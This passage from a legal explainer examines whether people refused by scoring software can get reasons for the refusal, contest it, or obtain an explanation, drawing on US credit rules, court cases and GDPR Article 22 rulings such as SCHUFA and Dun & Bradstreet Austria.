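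English courts follow a similar but more flexible rule from *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov*, a 1995 Court of Appeal case. The council had told a homeless man who had left Greece that it did not accept his account of harassment there. In court, an officer said that the man could reasonably have stayed in his home even if the harassment had occurred. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision and held that a court may accept later evidence that clarifies the stated reasons and, in exceptional cases, evidence that corrects or adds to them, but should be very cautious about evidence that contradicts them.

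Neither case settles how to treat an explanation that software produces after someone complains. A later breakdown of the score looks like clarification if the agency has kept the model and the file unchanged, but if the developer has since retrained the model, the breakdown describes a decision that nobody made at the time. An agency that wants to rely on such evidence should store the model version and inputs with each decision or, better, state the main factors in the original letter.

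The bar on later reasons also doesn't guarantee that the original ones were sincere. An official may have to stand by a reason that never motivated her, and whether that is good enough is a separate dispute. The bar mostly doesn't apply to private firms. A landlord who gives one reason in a letter and another in court may look dishonest, and the change can count heavily against him in a discrimination case, but no general rule stops him from offering the new reason.

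### The EU Court and systems that rewrite their own criteria

The right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a duty to give reasons. The article's text binds only the EU's own institutions and agencies. National authorities applying EU law are bound by a general principle with much the same content, and by Article 47 of the Charter, which guarantees an effective remedy before a court. The Court of Justice of the EU links the duty to give reasons to the right to an effective remedy because people need to know the grounds of a decision to judge whether to go to court.

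The Court applied this thinking to machine learning in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). A Belgian human rights group had challenged a law under which police check airline passengers' booking data against databases and against set criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The EU directive behind the law requires these criteria to be "pre-determined". The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human intervention or review. It added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, which could deprive that passenger of an effective remedy.

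A passenger must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue, though police do not have to reveal the criteria to him straight away. If he sues, he and the court must in principle be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, subject to limits for national security.

This is sometimes reported as a ban on AI in public decisions, which goes too far. The ruling interprets one directive on passenger data. A model that developers train once and then freeze does not rewrite its own criteria, so it might count as pre-determined even if it is just as hard to understand. The passage about effective remedies would still count against it, though the Court has yet to say how much. (Its *Dun and Bradstreet* ruling of 2025 concerns what people can demand under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.)

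### How courts have treated algorithms

American judges have mostly asked whether a person could check the result in her own case. Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS computed the scores from pupils' test results by a secret method, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them. The district would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, partly because a correction could have changed other teachers' scores. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge held that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and allowed their procedural claim to go to trial.

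The judge in the Houston case rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims and there was never a trial, although the ruling is often cited as if it had struck the system down. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify. The judge had also reasoned that SAS could keep its trade secrets, and that if the district could not offer due process without them, the remedy was to stop using the scores for dismissals.

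In Idaho, disclosure of a benefits formula led to a challenge to the formula itself. The state used it to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some of them received notices of a lower budget without an adequate explanation. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court upheld an order against these notices in 2015. The plaintiffs had meanwhile obtained the formula and the data behind it, and found that the state had discarded most of its records because they were incomplete or contained errors. In 2016 the trial judge held that the budget tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, and ordered the state to fix it. A claimant who learned from an individual letter that her assessment answers had lowered her budget would still not have known that the formula's weights came from bad data.

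European courts have put more emphasis on publishing how a system works. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court for such cases, considered AERIUS, software that officials used in granting permits to calculate how much nitrogen a farm or road would deposit on protected nature. A conservation group objected, and the court recognised that the group could hardly contest a calculation it could not inspect. The court required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. The duty therefore helped objectors who were not applying for a permit themselves.

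In April 2019, Italy's Council of State ruled on a simpler kind of program, an algorithm the education ministry had used to allocate newly hired teachers to schools. The ministry had sent some teachers to distant provinces they had not asked for, while colleagues with lower rankings got better places, and nobody could explain the results to them. The court ruled for the teachers. It accepted that public bodies may automate a task like this, but treated the algorithm as a legal rule written in mathematical form. It held that the people affected and the courts must be able to find out who wrote the algorithm, how it works, which data it uses and what priority it gives them, in terms that a person without technical training can follow. In further rulings that December, the same court held that a supplier's wish for confidentiality does not override this requirement.

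In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency group, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had found that BOSCO wrongly refused some eligible people, and had been asking for the code since 2018. The government had refused on grounds of security and intellectual property, and lower courts had agreed. The Supreme Court based its decision on the public's right to information, not on a duty to give reasons. The ruling therefore helps organisations with programmers, who can look for errors in the program's rules, more than a pensioner with a refusal letter, who still needs to know which fact about her the program got wrong.

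### Refused credit in the United States

The most developed private-sector duty comes from the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Regulation B, which implements it, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a notice of refusal must either contain a statement of specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can get one by asking within 60 days. The statement must give the principal reasons, and citing the lender's internal standards or saying that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is insufficient.

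The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds detail:

- Reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if an applicant may not see what they have to do with repaying a loan. "Age of automobile" is one example.
- The lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, though it need not list more than about four.
- It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.
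- If a person made the decision after the applicant passed the automated stage, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed.

Lenders often use a CFPB sample form with a checklist of reasons such as "Unable to verify credit references", but they cannot just tick the closest entry. Under the commentary on these forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in August 2026, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would mislead the applicant about what the lender considered.

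PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that lenders, like landlords, must name the supplier of a consumer report that contributed to a refusal. They must still state their reasons. A notice that mentions a credit report but not the unpaid debts in it breaks Regulation B.

The CFPB used to have guidance on how these requirements apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders that use complex algorithms. *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), by the law firm Cooley, summarised its warning that lenders may break the law if they use a model too complex for them to explain why they refused someone. A later circular dealt with the sample forms, and another with algorithmic scores in hiring. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists these among the documents the agency withdrew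 in May 2025. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to a document quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but CFPB staff are not to enforce or rely on the guidance while the review continues.

The regulation itself is still in force. The agency amended it in April 2026, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists changes to the rules on discrimination by effect, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, but none to those on refusal notices. Lenders therefore have no exemption for complex models. The 2022 warning follows fairly directly from the rule that reasons must be specific and accurate, although the federal regulator is now less likely to act on it.

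States may fill some of the gap. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct mistakes. Customers would then see a namesake's record even if it were not a principal reason for the refusal. But a customer who receives several hundred data points may still struggle to tell which ones mattered.

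### When the only true reason is a low score

Suppose the tenant applies for a loan, and the bank buys the same score and sets the same threshold of 60. The loan officer sees a score of 53 and refuses the loan. If the tenant asks why, the officer can truthfully say only that the score was too low, and Regulation B treats that answer as insufficient.

The bank has to go behind the score. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. The bank can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the threshold, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which she fell furthest below. With some invented averages, and a second applicant who has just started a new job, the comparison looks like this:

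| | Income ÷ rent | Eviction record | Job | Total, with base of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, at or just above threshold | 19 | −5 | 7 | 61 |
| Average, all applicants | 30 | −2 | 8 | 76 |
| The tenant | 30 | −25 | 8 | 53 |
| Second applicant | 15 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

The tenant falls short only on her eviction record, by 20 points on one comparison and 23 on the other. Her letter would give "eviction record" as the reason, and she would know immediately that something was wrong. The bank would have described the factor accurately even though the record was false. She would not learn that an eviction lowers the score by 25 points, so the letter would help her contest the false record much more than the scoring rule.

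The order of the second applicant's reasons depends on whom he is compared with. Compared with people who barely passed, he is 7 points short on his job and 4 on his income, so his job comes first. Compared with everyone, he is 15 short on income and 8 on his job, so his income comes first. The bank can list both, but with forty factors and room for about four, the choice of comparison could determine which ones he hears about. These shortfalls are also easy to calculate because the formula adds up points. In a model where the effect of an eviction depends on age, income and postcode, it may be unclear how many points to attribute to each factor.

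If a public agency had refused her a benefit on the same score, *Doody* and *Porter* would both suggest that giving her the score alone was inadequate, because it does not show how the agency resolved any question of fact or give her a way to detect an error. Under *Chenery*, an agency that cited only the score would have to defend the score, and could not later claim that it had refused her because of her income.

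The best precedent for giving scores without reasons is the funding council's rating, which a court let a public body issue without explanation. But experts had formed that rating by academic judgment, which is hard to put into words, and it concerned an institution's standing and funding. By contrast, somebody chose the inputs and weights of a tenant or benefit score and can write them down. Publishing the points scheme would solve most of the problem, since a claimant who knows the rules and her points for each item has a full reason for the result, even though the result is still just a score.

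An operator that can't get the factors from its supplier can't substitute a more presentable reason, such as "insufficient income", because the rule against ticking the closest box exists to prevent reasons that are specific but false. Its remaining option is to stop using the score for that kind of decision, as the Houston judge chose. Lenders may object that a more accurate model would wrongly refuse fewer people. They would have a point if they had to choose between an accurate model without reasons and a poor one with them. Often, though, the supplier knows the factors but prefers not to share them, and a bank can make disclosure a condition of buying the score.

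## When a decision counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR

The duty to give reasons can apply whether a person or a program made the decision, but Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions in which no human has a meaningful part. An organisation may not make such a decision about anything important unless one of three exceptions applies, and under two of them the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. Companies therefore have an incentive to argue that a human was involved.

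Legal limits on automated decisions predate the GDPR. As Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive extended the principle to other decisions in 1995, and the GDPR has applied since May 2018.

Under the GDPR, the *data subject* is the identifiable person whom personal data are about, and the *controller* is the body that decides why and how to process the data. If the tenant with the score of 53 lived in the EU, she would be the data subject, and the landlord and the screening company would probably both be controllers.

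### What has to be true for Article 22 to apply

Article 22(1) gives data subjects "the right not to be subject to" a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU treated this as three conditions, all of which must hold. Noguera introduces the judgment in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*.

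Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, a word the GDPR does not define. The Court reads it broadly, relying on recital 71, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the GDPR. Under that recital, a decision "may include a measure", and one example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Blocking a driver's account can therefore be a decision even if nobody writes a letter announcing it.

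The decision must also be based solely on automated processing, which includes *profiling*, the automated evaluation of things like a person's health, finances or performance at work. Article 22 does not mention AI, so a rule that rejects everyone who scores below 60 qualifies just as a neural network does.

Finally, the effect must be serious, meaning either legal or "similarly significant". A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an agency refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018, the test is whether the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or exclude or discriminate against them. Most targeted advertising doesn't meet this test, but refusing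 someone a home surely does, at least where apartments are scarce.

### The three exceptions

Article 22(2) permits a solely automated decision in these cases:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and a controller.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The data subject has given explicit consent.

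The contract exception depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". The 2018 guidelines are fairly strict, since a controller cannot rely on the exception if less intrusive means would achieve the same goal effectively. But the guidelines also allow for cases where volume alone makes human review impractical. A landlord with 5,000 applicants for a new building therefore has a better argument for letting software do at least the first sift than a landlord with six, who can read every file.

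Laws that authorise automated decisions often concern fraud or tax evasion, which recital 71 mentions. The GDPR requires people to give consent freely, which makes consent a harder exception for a company to use than it looks. An applicant who will lose the apartment if she refuses has little freedom to do so. Even where an exception applies, Article 22(4) allows a controller to base the decision on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

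### A prohibition, or a right that people must invoke?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22(1) is a right that people must invoke or a prohibition. If it is a right, a landlord can let software reject applicants until one of them objects. If it is a prohibition, he must qualify for an exception before the software rejects anyone, and a regulator can act even if no applicant has complained. The difference matters most to people who don't know that software decided their case, because they can't object to it.

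The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right that a person must invoke. The article uses the word "right" and comes directly after the right to object, in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of data subjects. But the exceptions make more sense if the article is a prohibition. A company would hardly need a person's explicit consent if it could make automated decisions about her until she objected. Recital 71 also states that such decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden.

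The regulators' guidelines interpret Article 22(1) as a prohibition, and the Court of Justice agreed in SCHUFA. It held that the provision lays down "a prohibition in principle" and that a controller can breach it even if nobody invokes it individually. That settled the interpretation of existing EU law, although the European Commission has since proposed new wording.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

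The SCHUFA case began when SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman, called OQ in the court papers, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

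OQ complained to the data protection regulator of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. Noguera explains that this was difficult because SCHUFA calculated the score automatically but did not decide on the loan, while a bank employee decided on the loan but relied heavily on the score. Each company could therefore say that it had not made a solely automated decision.

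In December 2023 the Court ruled for OQ on this point. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. As for the effect on applicants, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

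The Court was worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, and the bank generally wouldn't have it to give. Carmen Arroyo faced much the same gap between CoreLogic and the property manager. The Court's ruling, which applies different laws from those in Arroyo's case, places duties on the company that knows how the score works.

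The ruling therefore helps people who have never dealt with the scoring firm. The tenant applied to a landlord and may not know the screening company's name. If she lived in the EU and the landlord rejected nearly everyone who scored below 60, the screening company would itself have made an automated decision about her when it gave her a score of 53. Noguera expects the reasoning to extend to housing, employment, insurance and health.

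A scoring firm covered by Article 22 must rely on one of the article's exceptions. It usually has neither a contract with the people it scores nor their explicit consent, so it will often need a national law that authorizes the scoring. Germany has a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it complied with EU law, partly because it regulates how scores are used rather than how they are created. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court and did not order SCHUFA to stop scoring people. SCHUFA had already erased the score in dispute.

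The phrase "draws strongly" also creates a problem of proof. Suppose a screening company sells scores to two landlords, each of whom has 200 applicants who scored below 60. The first rejects 194 of them. The second phones previous landlords about all 200 and rejects 110. The score looks like a decision when the first landlord uses it and probably not when the second does, although the company did the same thing for both. An applicant knows only that a landlord rejected her, so she can't tell how heavily that landlord relied on the score. The company could also have its customers promise in their contracts not to rely heavily on the score, and she would struggle to show that they did so anyway. A court or regulator can demand the figures, which is one reason it matters that Article 22 is a prohibition.

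A decision can count as automated even if only bad scores are decisive. A bank might turn down half the people with good scores because of their income or the size of the loan. A bad score would still be enough for a refusal, and the people with bad scores are the ones who need to contest them.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

Before SCHUFA, according to Noguera, companies commonly assumed that they could avoid Article 22 by having a person take the final step. Regulators had already rejected the crudest version of this in their 2018 guidelines. They wrote that a controller cannot escape the article by having someone routinely apply the software's result without any real influence on it. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture, they wrote, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

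Applied to the tenant's 53, the guidelines would probably give these results:

| What happens after the software returns 53 | Is the refusal solely automated? |
|---|---|
| The software emails a refusal | Yes |
| A leasing agent compares 53 with 60 and sends the refusal | Yes, because the agent has no influence on the result |
| The agent reads the whole file but may not accept anyone below 60 | Yes, because the agent has no authority to change the result |
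| The software emails a refusal, and an agent reviews it if the applicant complains | Yes, because the review comes after the decision |
| The agent reads the file, phones her last landlord and sometimes accepts people below 60 | No |

An agent who has full authority but sees only the number 53 would probably fail the test too, because she can't consider the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in April 2023, in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. It told the court that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that employees in Kraków reviewed the evidence before deactivating anyone. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal judges rejected it because Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in the decisions was much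 more than symbolic.

This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company. A deactivated driver can't see what happened in an office in another country, but Uber can produce its instructions, logs and reviewers' notes. A company that keeps no such records may lose even if its staff reviewed the case carefully.

The Ola ruling shows that a decision can fall under Article 22 without ending someone's work. The court found that Ola made solely automated decisions through its system's deductions from drivers' earnings and through the profiles of fraud risk and earnings it used to manage their work. Each can reduce a driver's income without anyone telling the driver that their status has changed.

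The guidelines focus mainly on what the reviewer does, while the Court of Justice in SCHUFA looked at how often the result followed the score. These tests can give different answers for a bank whose loan officers spend an hour on every low-scoring application, have full authority to approve it, and still refuse 97% because the score is good at predicting who won't repay. The officers' involvement is meaningful under the guidelines, but under SCHUFA the bank arguably still draws strongly on the score, since a low one leads to refusal in almost all cases.

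A high rate of agreement should probably be treated as strong evidence of reliance, but not as proof. Otherwise an accurate score would count as a decision merely because careful people kept reaching the same conclusion. A regulator could check by giving the officers some files without the scores. If they approved many of the applicants whom they had refused after seeing a low score, those refusals had depended mainly on the score. The Court didn't have to address this in SCHUFA, because the Wiesbaden court had already found strong reliance as a matter of fact.

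### The fine against Uber

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group. The regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

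The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customers' reviews were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the reviews stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about these decisions.

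A decision can be based "solely" on automated processing even when the data includes human judgments, as with the deactivations that resulted from passengers' reviews. A passenger who gives a driver two stars is judging one ride. No passenger decided that the driver should lose his account, and according to the authority's findings, nobody at Uber did either.

The Board says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. If the fine is upheld, other companies will have a strong reason to check whether their reviewers have any effect on decisions. The fine would not compensate the complainants, so a driver who lost months of income would need to claim damages separately, and the last of the incidents happened in 2022. The drivers had an organisation to bring their complaints together, but the tenant with her single rejection has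 none.

### The United Kingdom reverses the default

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now replaced Article 22. Rijo reports that Articles 22A to 22D, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect on 5 February 2026. They generally permit significant automated decisions if the controller provides safeguards. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

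A landlord in Leeds therefore no longer has to show that automated refusals are necessary for a contract, authorised by a specific law or based on explicit consent. He still needs a lawful ground for processing the tenant's data, and he must let her contest the refusal and obtain human intervention. Under the old rule she could argue that the decision should never have been automated, but now she will usually have to argue that the refusal was wrong or that the landlord ignored the safeguards.

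The UK's new articles are clearer than the EU's about what makes a decision solely automated. Article 22A defines such a decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying the definition must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The definition doesn't settle whether a scoring firm can be the decision-maker. British courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it does not bind them because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU.

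### The EU's unfinished rewrite

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its proposal would have presented Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised this as a move away from the general ban on such decisions.

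The change of form might matter less than it seems, because "forbidden unless one of three conditions holds" and "allowed only if one of three conditions holds" permit the same decisions. But dropping the word "right" could still influence how courts resolve doubtful cases, and it would remove the wording that shows people the protection belongs to them.

The Commission also wanted to relax the contract exception, which would probably have a larger effect. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. For example, if a bank's staff could assess a loan application in two days, a strict reading of the present rule makes it hard for the bank to show that an instant automated refusal is necessary. Under the Commission's approach, the availability of staff would no longer count against the bank. Since most loans, leases and jobs involve a contract,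 the exception could cover many of the decisions that people most want to contest, although the safeguards would still apply.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, at first seemed to reject both changes. Its opening draft was the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's changes to Article 22.

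The amendment came back in a different form two months later. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April explaining the second draft, the Council's presidency promised to preserve the prohibition, its limited exceptions and the reference to a right, but it restored the Commission's point about contracts in recital 38. The Council's third draft, from May (Council of the EU, 2026), keeps this approach and adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. This compares automated methods only with each other, so a bank would not have to consider whether an employee could do the job.

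By May, the governments' draft had rejected the Commission's new framing but kept the part that would make automation easier to justify. The draft leaves the text of the contract exception unchanged and puts the clarification in a recital, which can guide interpretation but can't override an article. The clarification's effect would therefore depend largely on how courts read the word "necessary".

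Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council circulated it the next day as document ST 14756/26 (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) summarises the position's main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22. This may mean the governments made no further major change to the article, but it is weak evidence about the exact wording of the contract exception.

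The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can start. Rudl reports that it should do so in February 2027, and members have already proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Until the two institutions agree on a text, Article 22 applies in the EU as it stood when the Court decided SCHUFA.

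## What Article 22 lets the affected person demand

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, someone who faces a solely automated decision can obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", express their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards are a minimum, since the words "at least" come before them. They apply when the controller relies on a contract or explicit consent. If a national law authorises the decision instead, that law must lay down suitable safeguards, which may differ from these.

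Article 22(3) doesn't cover decisions that fit none of the exceptions. A person subject to such a decision can argue that the controller should never have automated it. This complaint is stronger, but she may have to take it to a regulator or a court, even though she only wanted someone in the landlord's office to look at her file.

### What each safeguard adds

Human intervention means that a person with the power to change the result reviews the case. Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, that reviewer should also consider anything the affected person has added.

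Human intervention alone would do little for the tenant with the namesake's eviction in her file, because a leasing agent could read the file and refuse her again in good faith. The right to express her view lets her add something the file lacks, such as a letter from her last landlord, whether or not she alleges a mistake. The right to contest the decision lets her claim that the refusal was wrong and ask the landlord to change it. Article 22 doesn't spell out that he has to answer her objection, but he presumably does, since otherwise the right to contest would add nothing to the right to express a view.

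The legal scholar Emre Bayamlıoğlu developed a fuller reading of the right to contest in a 2022 article in *Regulation & Governance*. He treats the right as a due process provision, meaning a guarantee of fair procedure, and uses it to determine how much transparency the GDPR requires. He works out what a person needs to know to challenge a decision, whereas much of the earlier debate asked how detailed an explanation had to be.

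On this approach, the information a controller must give the tenant depends on what she might dispute. She needs much more information to dispute the 25-point penalty than to show that the eviction isn't hers. A company could fairly object that a right to contest can't imply a right to all the information that might help.

### What Article 22 leaves open

Article 22(3) does not specify a time limit, the permitted grounds, who decides or what that person can order, all of which rules on appeals normally set.

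Article 12(3) gives a controller one month to tell people what it has done about a request under Articles 15 to 22, and two more months if the number or complexity of requests makes this necessary. If the tenant first asks for her data and then contests the refusal, she may wait two months for both answers, or six if the controller extends both deadlines. Article 22 does not require the landlord to keep the apartment free in the meantime.

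Article 22 doesn't list grounds for contesting a decision, which probably helps her. She can dispute the record, the inference from it, the size of the penalty or the threshold, and the landlord can't dismiss any of these as the wrong kind of objection. He can still find her unconvincing, because Article 22 sets no standard of proof. Article 5 helps her somewhat with the facts, because it requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that their data are accurate.

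The reviewer works for the controller, and Article 22(3) doesn't require an independent one, so the agent who sent the refusal could also reject the challenge.

The article doesn't specify remedies either. A landlord who accepts that the eviction was another woman's has no explicit duty to offer the tenant the apartment. If he refuses to act on her request at all, Article 12(4) requires him to give his reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. His duties are less clear if he reviews the case and reaches the same result.

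### The dispute over a right to explanation

To contest a decision, a person first needs to know something about how the controller made it. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to learn that an automated decision exists and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide the same information even if she doesn't ask. Article 14 covers data that a controller obtained from someone else, so a screening company that buys court records may have to inform people who have never heard of it.

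Lawyers spent years arguing about whether these provisions give people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that they do not. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, which is not binding, but is missing from the safeguards in Article 22(3). Article 15(1)(h) also repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which apply before the controller has decided anything, when it can describe only how its system works in general. Wachter and her coauthors warned that the GDPR's protection against automated decisions might therefore turn out to be toothless.

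Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that a right to meaningful information about the logic involved is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and must at least enable her to exercise her rights. They also doubted that a system's general workings can be separated so neatly from a particular result, because someone who knows how the system treats its inputs, and knows her own inputs, can often work out why she got her result.

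If Wachter and her colleagues were right, the screening company would only have to tell the tenant that it considers income, eviction records and time in the current job. She has never been evicted, so she would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong. On Selbst and Powles's reading, the company would have to tell her enough to see that an eviction record had counted against her.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

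The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) largely settled the dispute in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which indicated that she was not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The Federal Administrative Court considered this too little for her to understand how the company had produced the score. The ruling became final, but the company gave her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing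 the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

CK went back to court. The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet owed her, and the expert listed these items as a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

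The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check, because the explanation CK received was apparently about a different result from the one that had harmed her. The score that Dun & Bradstreet had shown her indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

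The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced. The court reasoned, much as Bayamlıoğlu had, that the main purpose of this information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

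The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and she must be able to tell which of her data the controller used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press summary of the ruling, adds that she must be able to understand how the controller used them. A complicated system doesn't excuse the controller from this duty. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

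The Court held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. It left open whether a person can demand the formula in addition to an explanation, so controllers may not always be entitled to withhold it. The tenant's formula has only four terms, and a short letter listing her points for each would probably meet the Court's standard. If the model had several hundred inputs, the formula might fill many pages and she might learn almost nothing from it.

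The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far changes in her data would have led to a different result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary published the following week, presents this as a requirement, but the CJEU only said that the Vienna court could accept it. Whether such an explanation helps someone contest a decision depends on which changes the company reports, as it did for Kenji, the job applicant. The tenant would spot the mistake if she learned that she would have scored 78 without the eviction record, but not if she learned only that a higher income would have taken her past 60.

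The Court dealt separately with whether the data are correct. People can check this under the opening sentence of Article 15(1), which gives them access to their personal data. This access may help the tenant more than the right to an explanation, because a company could explain its scoring clearly and truthfully while the eviction in her file was another woman's. CK could likewise demand the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had prepared for the mobile operator. Dun & Bradstreet would then have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had shown her.

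### Who decides what is secret

Austrian law had favored Dun & Bradstreet because it generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR prohibits such a rule because the interests on each side must be weighed case by case. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

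This takes the decision about secrecy away from the company, which has an interest in the answer. It may also help with verification, because a judge could check the other scores the expert had asked for and tell CK whether hers followed the same rule, without revealing anything about the other people.

According to the commentary, consumers still have no direct right to learn how much weight each item of data carries. A regulator may well decide that they should be told, but they will usually have to complain first and then wait. The judgment doesn't make clear whether a company must send material to the regulator every time it withholds something, or only once there is a dispute. If regulators had to examine every formula a company wanted to keep secret, they would probably need many more staff.

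### When one company refuses and another has the file

CK knew that Dun & Bradstreet had scored her. In a case that ended in two decisions by Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, in October 2026, the privacy notices did not make clear which companies would receive an applicant's data.

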